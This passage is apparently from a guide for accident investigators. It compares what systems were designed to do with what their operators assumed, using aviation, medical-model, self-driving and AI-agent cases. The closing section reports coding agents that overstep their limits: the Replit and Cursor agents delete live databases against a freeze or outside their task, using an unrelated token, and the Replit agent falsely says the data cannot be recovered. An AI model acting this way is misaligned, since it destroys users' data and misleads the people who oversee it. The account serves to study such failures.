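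The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would notice the aircraft pitching down and correct it at once. Boeing took this assumption from guidance by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and used it for all its models.

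Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it produced the fault by moving the stabilizer directly. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake and caused warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of these together. MCAS could activate again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it. On the Lion Air flight, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few.

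Another crew had experienced the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight. The captain cut off the electric trim, which moves the stabilizer, then switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew flew on by hand and landed safely, but the NTSB found that none of the crews on the three flights responded as Boeing had assumed.

Indonesian investigators, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, said Boeing had followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. But Fortune (2020) reports that during early development in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to an unwanted activation and concluded that it could be "catastrophic". Although this was only one pilot, Boeing's assumption had to hold for slow pilots as well as average ones, so the slow response was a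 good reason to investigate.

Most airline pilots did not know MCAS existed, according to a congressional report quoted in Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. Indonesia's investigators told the victims' families that the lack of guidance in manuals and training had made the crews' task harder. They also said that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines, as The Jakarta Post (2019) reported. An investigator who checked only whether Boeing had followed the guidelines might therefore have missed the problem.

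### The four accidents side by side

| | Patriot | Ariane 5 | Therac-25 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed function | Track and shoot down aircraft and, after changes, Scuds | Measure orientation and movement; shut down after a software error | Deliver the prescribed radiation, with software guarding against overdoses | Push the nose down when it is too high |
| Condition it depended on | A restart at least every 20 hours | A velocity value of no more than 32,767 | No dangerous software errors | A true sensor reading, or a quick correction by the pilots |
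| Matching assumption | Project office: batteries run for less than eight hours at a time | Project partners: the Ariane 4 units suit Ariane 5 | Hospitals and AECL: an overdose is impossible | Boeing: pilots correct an unwanted activation at once |
| Evidence for the condition | Israeli measurements; GAO's check of the code | Recovered units; a simulation that reproduced the failure | The same error on the Therac-20, without injuries | Flight recorders; Boeing's safety assessment |
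| Evidence for the assumption | Officials' statements; nothing from the crew | The agreed specification and test plans | Letters, legal testimony and a technician's reply | Boeing's safety assessment and its presentation to the NTSB |
| When they parted | 1990–91, when batteries moved to fixed sites in the Gulf | When the project adopted the units for a faster trajectory | By late 1982, when AECL offered a machine without some of the older interlocks | During development, before the first airline flight |
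| Who could have noticed | Project office, from 11 February 1991 | Test engineers and reviewers | AECL, from mid-1985 | Boeing, from 2012 |

Providers held some of the most important false beliefs. The Patriot Project Office was wrong about how soldiers used the batteries, and Boeing was wrong about how pilots would respond. The project office's belief also affected what crews knew, because it thought nobody ran a battery long enough to need an exact time limit and so saw no need to give them one. An investigator should record what the provider believed about its users alongside what the users believed about the system. Providers often leave such beliefs unrecorded, but safety regulation made Boeing write down its assumptions about pilots.

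### How mismatches arise

Mismatches arise in at least six ways, and each leaves its own kind of evidence.

| How it arises | What it looks like in the evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse in a new setting | Test data from the old setting, none from the new one, and a remark that the system has worked before | Ariane 5's measuring units |
| Longer or heavier use | An error that grows with running time or load and disappears after a restart | The Patriot's clock |
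| A removed safeguard | The same fault in an older version, without the harm | The Therac-25's missing interlocks |
| An assumed human response | A response time or the word "immediate" in a safety assessment, with no realistic test behind it | Boeing's assumption about pilots |
| An unstated limit | A number in the code that does not appear in the instructions | The velocity limit in Ariane 5's units |
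| Gradual drift in use | No decision to point to, but a clear difference between early and recent records | The FAA's delegation of safety checks to Boeing |

The risk in reusing software is easy to miss because a good record looks like evidence of safety. Leveson and Turner argue that safety is a quality of the system in which people use the software, not of the software itself. An investigator should therefore ask which conditions in the old setting helped keep the software safe. Ariane 4 built up horizontal velocity more slowly than Ariane 5, and the Therac-20 had interlocks, but neither fact would appear in a record that shows only that the software worked.

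With **longer or heavier use**, the investigator can plot the error against running time. In GAO's figures for the Patriot, the range gate's shift grew almost linearly, by about 7 metres for every hour since the last restart. A random hardware fault would be unlikely to produce such a steady drift. The pattern can also mislead a technician, who will find nothing wrong if they restart the system before testing it.

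When a safeguard has been removed, it helps to compare the parts and functions of the old and new versions and ask what now does the job of each missing one. A safeguard that looks independent in the new diagram may not be. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. Such a backup might fail together with the software it is meant to check.

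An **assumed human response** often appears as a single number or word, so investigators should ask where it came from and how much people's responses vary. Three crews responded to MCAS in three different ways, which suggests that the problem was a confusing situation rather than one careless crew. A realistic test would include every alarm the fault sets off and use participants who don't know which fault is coming.

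When a system's limits are unstated, it can be unclear whether the system was faulty or its users operated it outside its intended conditions. *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) points out that GAO does not say whether the Patriot's requirements set a maximum running time. If they did, the crew at Dhahran exceeded the operating conditions, probably without knowing it. If they did not, the battery had a limit of about 20 hours that nobody had chosen. The Ariane board thought such limits should have to be declared for mission-critical equipment.

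**Gradual drift** is the hardest to pinpoint in time. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees carry out some safety checks on its behalf, an arrangement it intended mainly for well-understood or low-risk designs. According to the House Transportation Committee, the agency delegated 28 of 87 tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing in 2013 (32%), and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). Each transfer may have seemed reasonable, but together they left the FAA relying heavily on Boeing to report problems. The committee found several cases in which the Boeing employees doing this work did not pass on important safety information, because no rule required them to.

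Drift can happen without a rule change or even a decision. If the Patriot crews had begun with six-hour shifts and added an hour each week, there would have been no obvious moment to ask about the clock. Investigators should therefore compare usage data from the system's first weeks with data from just before the failure, even when everyone says nothing changed.

One accident can involve several of these. The Army used the Patriot against a new kind of target, ran it for longer than its designers expected and gave crews no clear limit on how long to run it. All three pass the counterfactual test fairly well, so an investigator doesn't need to assign the accident to only one category.

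### When a false assumption explains something

An investigator learns nothing from finding a mismatch between design and assumptions if every failure counts as one. After almost any accident, someone can be said to have assumed something false. When a tyre bursts, the driver had assumed it was sound. When the Mars Climate Orbiter missed its path, the navigators had assumed the file was in newton-seconds. Both statements are true, but they add nothing to "the tyre was worn" or "the software used the wrong units".

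Causal tests alone can't determine which cause of a failure was more important. Ladkin shows that the Patriot would have tracked properly if its programmers had either represented the time correctly or kept the inaccurate representation and used time relative to the radar pulses. Neither choice was logically the more important cause, so ranking them requires knowledge of software engineering. Similarly, "the software had an error" and "the hospitals wrongly trusted the software" can both be true, and the investigator has to decide which explanation is more useful.

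Comparing a system's design with its operators' assumptions is most useful when the same equipment works in one setting and fails in another. The inertial measuring units worked on Ariane 4 but failed on Ariane 5, and the Patriot could track a Scud soon after a restart but not after running for many hours. In both cases, the setting mattered. With the burst tyre, the comparison is between a good tyre and a bad one, which gives the driver a reason to replace the tyre but little guidance on how to use it. The units error on the Mars orbiter was the same kind of defect.

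Both software errors and AECL's assumptions contributed to the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson and Turner say that software errors were an unusual cause, since most computer-related accidents come from flaws in the requirements. But one of the errors was harmless on a machine with interlocks, so AECL's assumption that the Therac-25 could do without them also mattered. The repairs support this view, since fixing each software flaw as it was found did not make the machine safe, and the final changes included hardware safeguards against software errors.

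An informative description should also predict which corrections will fail. The 737 MAX offers a rough test. If the main problem in the first crash was that pilots had not heard of MCAS, explaining the symptoms and the right procedure should have made another much less likely. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered Boeing's flight manual to include such an explanation. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches that cut off the electric trim and apparently used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

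This is only one flight, and the flight recorder does not show what training the crew had received. But it counts against the idea that ignorance of MCAS was the whole problem, and fits better with the NTSB's finding that Boeing had relied on pilots to respond quickly and correctly without considering how all the alarms would affect their response. Replacing the faulty sensor would not have been enough either, because the second aircraft had a different sensor that was wrong by about 59 degrees, compared with about 20 on the first.

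Some of what went wrong was still ordinary failure. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors for the crash. The aircraft had a miscalibrated sensor that maintenance staff did not identify. It would be silly to redescribe this as "the airline assumed that the sensor was accurate", because the airline needed a working sensor and a way to find bad ones.

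Hindsight is also a danger, because investigators who know the outcome can easily invent an assumption that fits it. The best protection is to find the assumption in a document written before the accident. For Ariane 5, the engineers had listed seven risky variables and decided to leave three unprotected. A reviewer would have needed to check only the assumptions behind those three, and the trajectory data would have shown that one was wrong.

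Few projects leave a list of their assumptions, so the investigator may have to write one. The investigator can test the list by asking an engineer who has not heard how the accident happened what they would measure to check each assumption. "The pilots will cope" gives the engineer little to measure, whereas "A pilot who does not expect the fault will correct the trim within three seconds, with the control column shaking and two other warnings showing" is specific enough to test in a simulator.

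## Prediction models and automated vehicles in conditions they were not built for

The limit that brought down Ariane 5 was a number in the code, and an engineer who knew where to look could have found it. Machine-learning models seldom contain a limit that clear. Their developers collect examples, choose a target for the model to predict, and use a training program to adjust the model until its predictions fit the examples. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of examples kept out of the training.

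Such a model is designed to predict the chosen target about as well as it did on the test set, for cases that resemble the training data. Most of its operating conditions are unstated parts of that resemblance. A model trained on one hospital's records may depend on how quickly that hospital's laboratory returns blood tests, even though nobody decided that it should. An investigator has to work out such conditions from the source of the examples, the exact meaning of the target and how the developers scored the test.

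### How good a model has to be

Deployers often assume that an accurate model is accurate enough for their task. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares the performance a model can realistically reach with the performance its task needs. Voicemail transcription software is useful even if it gets some words wrong, but a court transcript needs nearly every word right. Checking whether a face matches a phone's owner is much easier than identifying a stranger filmed from an odd angle in bad light, and police who relied on software for the harder task have arrested the wrong people.

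Saxena and colleagues use the term "AI mismatch" for a shortfall in a model's performance. The mismatch also involves a false deployer assumption whenever someone deploys the model believing it is good enough. They count as performance only what helps with the real task, so a tool for social workers can predict accurately and still perform badly if its predictions have no bearing on the social workers' decisions.

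The study draws on 774 cases. Of these, 261 involved harm, 64 were common applications such as Siri and fraud detection, and 449 were case studies from industry. The researchers left out deliberate misuse and merged similar incidents. They sorted the causes of problems into seven factors and drew a three-by-three grid for each, with the riskiest combinations marked in red. Three main grids cover required performance, differences in performance between groups of people, and the cost of errors. Four supporting grids cover the quality of the data, information the model lacks, how many errors users expect, and how easily people can catch and fix errors.

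The grids are a good source of questions to ask before building anything. They are weaker as evidence because the researchers already knew which cases had ended in harm when they looked for causes. The number of cases also can't show how common such shortfalls are, because the harmful cases came mostly from databases of harm.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scored each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

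Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing would produce 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63.

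The patients had 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It therefore caught 843:

843 ÷ 2,552 ≈ 33% of the sepsis cases,

843 ÷ 6,971 ≈ 12% of the alerts.

Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and they would often have learned nothing new. Of the patients with sepsis that the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

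In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained the gap in accuracy. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and set its start at the time clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who already suspected an infection could raise the score by ordering them. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had acted.

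Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh said the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently, and did not accuse the company of miscalculating. The problem was therefore mostly a mismatch between the model's design and what hospitals expected of it. Epic had built a model of what clinicians would do, while hospitals wanted one that would tell clinicians something they did not know.

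The original model also had unwritten operating conditions. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Its AUC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

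In 2022 Epic released a revised model trained on a clinical definition of sepsis. Each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. By August 2025 the revised model was in use at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts.

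| Evaluation | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | Original | 0.76–0.83 | – | – |
| Michigan, 2021 | Original | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Original | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (fixed in advance) | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Revised | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed in advance) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Revised | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

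The revised model is clearly better. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for it, and this time the outside results broadly agree. But about three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

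Dutta and colleagues show that a sepsis model's measured accuracy depends on how sepsis is defined and which patients are included. The same scores gave an AUC of 0.94 under the definition used for reporting hospital quality, 0.89 under the clinical definition and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The mix of patients mattered even more. About 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC under the clinical definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A hospital that planned to use the model mainly on its wards would be wrong to expect 0.89.

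Even the clinical definition depends partly on what doctors do, because an infection counts as suspected only when someone has taken a culture and given antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore leaves out sepsis that nobody treated.

Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently for five and a half months, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians, before the hospitals considered using it. This check would have exposed the original problem. Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases a month, so one month would have been enough to see that the model missed most of them. The estimated share caught would have been 33%, give or take six percentage points. The trial would have meant a month's delay and some weeks of work for people who can extract and label the records. A small hospital with five cases a month would need four years to be as sure, so it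 would have to pool its results with similar hospitals. A silent trial also can't establish that alerts save lives, and neither of the 2026 studies measured that.

### Predicting cost when the question was need

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a care programme that had a similar problem with its prediction target. The programme chose patients by their predicted medical costs. Black patients cost less, so the model scored them as less ill than they were.

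Better predictions would not have helped, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the programme predicts every patient's cost exactly and admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000 a year. White patients cost $2,000 a year for each chronic illness, and Black patients cost $1,500 because they see doctors less often. A white patient then qualifies with four illnesses, while a Black patient needs six, because five cost only $7,500.

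This model would pass an ordinary test of accuracy and a test of whether it predicted costs equally well for both groups. A team using Saxena and colleagues' grid on differences between groups would find the problem only if it applied their definition of performance and measured how well the model identified need. The sepsis model's target recorded when doctors acted, and this model's target recorded what someone paid for. In medicine, and probably elsewhere, it helps to ask who had to act before an example could enter the data, and whether they did so equally for everyone.

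Counting chronic illnesses by race among patients with the same score would have exposed this before or during deployment. An analyst could have made the comparison in days, because insurance claims usually contain diagnoses as well as costs. The count would probably have understated the gap, since people who rarely see a doctor also have undiagnosed illnesses. Blood tests and blood pressure readings would show the gap more accurately but take longer to collect. Kroll and colleagues still use the case as an example of poor risk perception in 2026, and it remains useful because the mistake is easy to repeat.

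### What an operational design domain covers

Developers of automated vehicles try to write down each vehicle's operating conditions, which they call the operational design domain. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US Department of Transportation introduced the idea in a 2016 policy, which said the domain should include the roads, area, speeds and environmental conditions in which a vehicle can drive itself.

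In 2018, Uber was testing automated cars in Tempe, Arizona. Its software would take control only on routes the company had mapped in advance. Uber also set a top speed of 45 miles an hour and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed driving at night. The person in the driver's seat had to watch for bad weather.

These limits describe places and weather but cover little of what other people on the road might do. A car can be well inside its domain when it encounters something its designers left out.

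### The Tempe crash

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crossing. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the car reported no faults. The table, based on the NTSB's reconstruction, shows what the software did during those seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
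|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round it |
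| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alarm and a plan to slow gently |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that the object was moving steadily across the road. It could have predicted the path of a pedestrian away from a crossing, but only by tracking someone it had consistently labelled as a pedestrian. The designers had not included crossing the road away from a crossing among a pedestrian's possible goals.

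Other people at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed the road away from marked crossings. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber also trained operators for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies. An investigator who compared the training material with the software's design would have seen the contradiction before the crash.

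The software's braking rules made things worse. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency it waited one second before responding, because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It did not warn the operator during that second. It then braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

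At the permitted rate, the car would have needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and it had 1.2 seconds left. The car itself was capable of more. Police tests found that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. From 43 miles an hour, or 19.3 metres a second, it could have stopped in

19.3² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres,

and it was about 22 metres away. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at much less than the actual 39 miles an hour.

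Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies had sensible reasons for this, because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. But the replacement was in some ways less capable. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo, but in a British laboratory's track tests a standard model also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

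### The person who was supposed to intervene

Uber relied on the operator to make up for all these limits. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The operator's phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact.

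The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works, as contributing causes. The ranking is debatable, because either an attentive operator or a better-designed car would very probably have saved the woman who was killed. Uber's failings are also more useful to study for preventing another crash, since the NTSB concluded that people in general are very bad at watching automation for rare failures.

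Uber could have tested its belief about its operators, just as Boeing could have tested its belief that pilots would correct the trim at once. Uber already had evidence that its belief was wrong. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, although it checked the cameras inside the cars only occasionally, usually after someone had reported a problem. In the autumn of 2017, it also reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

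Uber could probably have found most of this with two checks that required little work. It could have moved one of its dummies across the closed course with a bicycle, in the dark, while the software drove. It already had the course and the dummies, so the test would mainly have taken a few nights' work. It could also have watched ten minutes of video a week for each of its 254 operators in Tempe, which comes to about 42 hours a week, or less than three hours for each of its 16 supervisors.

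Getting Volvo's braking to work alongside Uber's software would have cost more, but Uber did it within nine months of the crash by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which commands should take priority. Uber's new software also no longer discarded an object's history or held back the brakes. In a simulation of the crash, it braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. The result is good evidence that Uber had fixed this failure, but its engineers already knew the scenario, so it is rather weak evidence that the software would handle a different one.

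### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis. When a car's software can't interpret a situation with confidence, it can send a question to a remote assistant. In the autumn of 2025, people began to complain about Waymo's cars driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal in Texas while the bus displays its stop signals.

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October after an incident in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 more incidents. According to School Bus Fleet, five of those in Austin happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Waymo finished updating its cars by 17 November and announced a formal recall in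 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas to suspend its service in school districts.

On 12 January 2026, an automated vehicle in Austin again passed a stopped school bus. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car, which was empty, stopped correctly and then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arms out and children were boarding. Nobody was hurt.

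The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave the wrong answer. The picture may have been poor, the question may have been confusing, or the assistant may have seen other cars passing and concluded that the bus was about to leave. Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, which is relevant to whether Waymo's cars are worse than people but does not excuse a system that had already stopped and then started again. Software that recognised buses better would have prevented this incident only if it had kept the car stopped without consulting the assistant, or despite the assistant's answer.

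School buses are a normal part of traffic in Austin, so the cars were not obviously outside their operational design domain. The weak point on 12 January, as in Tempe, was an assumption about a person. Uber's operator had to stay alert through hours in which almost nothing happened, while Waymo's assistant, working from another state, had to judge a scene for a car that relied on the reply.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo says it has had no citations involving school buses since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays,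 and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

Before carrying passengers in Austin, Waymo could have borrowed a bus and staged stops on both sides of the road, with remote assistants answering as they would on a normal day. It could also have slipped recorded clips of buses into the assistants' work. If they judged 300 clips without a mistake, Waymo could be 95% confident that their error rate was below about 1%. At 20 seconds a clip, this would take under two hours of staff time. Even a 1% error rate might be too high for a fleet that meets school buses every day. In that case, it was reasonable for the school district to ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were getting on and off buses. Waymo would have lost a few hours of business on school days until it could show that the problem was solved.

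## Chatbots and AI agents given work on untested assumptions

Epic's model was built to predict sepsis and Uber's software to drive a car, so investigators could at least start from each system's purpose. A general-purpose language model has no single designed function. Its provider trains it to follow almost any kind of instruction, and the deployer then gives it a prompt, tools and permissions for a particular job, such as handling refunds or writing code. In effect, the deployer finishes the design, often without the tests that engineers would run on a new product.

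The prompt is the easiest part of that design to misread, because an instruction in it can look like an enforced limit. The model processes "Never refund more than £50" as text, along with everything else it reads, and will usually comply. If the limit is set in the payment tool, the tool rejects larger refunds whatever the model does. An investigator can check whether a limit was enforced or only requested by asking whether the forbidden action would have gone through if the agent had tried it.

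Requests can look reliable for a long time. Suppose an agent follows an instruction on 99.9% of the occasions when it matters. A deployer who watches the first 50 has about a 95% chance of seeing no violation. But over 1,000 occasions, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

That may be acceptable if a violation means a clumsy e-mail, but not if it means the loss of a company's database.

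### The Replit deletion

Replit users describe an app in ordinary language, and an AI agent writes the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had spent more than a week building an app this way when the agent deleted the app's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that it happened during what Lemkin described as a "code and action freeze".

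SaaStr later published its own account, and Replit confirmed parts of it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database and that this "should never be possible". Replit said in an announcement carried by PulseAugur that its apps had until then used one database for both development and live customer data.

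| What the user assumed | What the product did | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| The freeze was binding | The agent could still change code and data | Mainly SaaStr's |
| Test data and live data were apart | One database held both | SaaStr and Replit agree |
| The agent was right that nobody could restore the data | Backups existed, and SaaStr got its data back | SaaStr's; Replit confirms that it had backups |

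Replit had built its product so that an app's test and live versions shared a database, but SaaStr "never thought" they would. Lemkin could have found this out in a few minutes by adding an invented customer to the test version and looking for it in the live app.

The freeze was harder to test. Lemkin could have asked the agent for a harmless change during the freeze. If the agent had made the change, he would have known that nothing was enforcing the freeze. A refusal would have shown much less, since the agent might still comply with the next request. SaaStr says the agent kept changing code despite repeated instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters. If those warnings came before the deletion, Lemkin already had good evidence that the freeze wasn't enforced.

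The false statement about recovery did not contribute to the deletion, so an investigator should treat it as a separate failure. It could easily have made the loss permanent. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it had no sound basis for an answer. Masad, quoted by The Stack, said users could restore a whole project with one click.

Why the agent deleted the data is much less clear. The evidence is what TechTarget says appeared to be screenshots of Lemkin's chat with the agent, in which the agent said it had panicked after some database queries came back empty. As with a chain of thought, this may not be the real reason. AI Investigations, an online guide for people who investigate AI incidents, advises treating an agent's statements about itself as "artifacts, not testimony". Logs could at least show whether the queries came back empty. Masad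 promised a post-mortem, but AI Investigations had found no published investigation by June 2026.

Replit began separating the databases within days. According to its current documentation, the agent accesses live data through a read-only copy. Unlike the eleven warnings, this copy would prevent the agent from deleting live records through it, even if the agent ignored every instruction.

### The PocketOS deletion

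PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is founder Jer Crane's first-hand account of what happened to the company in April 2026.

On 24 April the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for tests. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command, which Crane says deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its backups.

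The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records and e-mails. Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to everything in the account. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Crane, however, writes that customers could not limit what their tokens could access at all.

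Railway is probably right about its own product, but its narrower tokens might not have helped. These project tokens limit where someone can act, for example to one project or environment. A token for managing the domains of live services would presumably need access to the live environment, where the database was. PocketOS needed a token that limited the kinds of action it allowed, so that permission to change a domain did not include permission to delete storage. Crane could have discovered the problem by trying to delete an empty test volume with the token.

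Railway had made assumptions too. Customers who deleted a volume from its dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through its API, the interface for other software, took effect immediately. Railway had built the API for engineers' scripts, and Abdelwahab acknowledges that AI agents are stretching the assumptions behind it.

On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had lost data by deleting the wrong live volume with the same command. The report did not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. Yet when Crane reported the loss of the PocketOS database, Railway's chief executive answered, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." If he was surprised and not just dismayed, he understood the API less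 well than the employee who had answered the earlier report.

The earlier loss involved the same command but apparently no agent, which shows that immediate deletion was dangerous whoever sent the command. A more careful agent would have left that danger in place for everyone else. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume at Railway, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover what the agent did. A sensible employee would have understood the point of the rule, and whoever wrote it probably assumed that the agent would too.

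Crane also cites Cursor's claim that its guardrails can stop commands that could destroy live systems. It is unclear whether those guardrails were switched on, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Amazon's "user error"

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let its coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. According to the Financial Times' sources, as reported by The Decoder, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon disputed the story in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. It said the event had affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

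In the Financial Times story *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which would normally be required.

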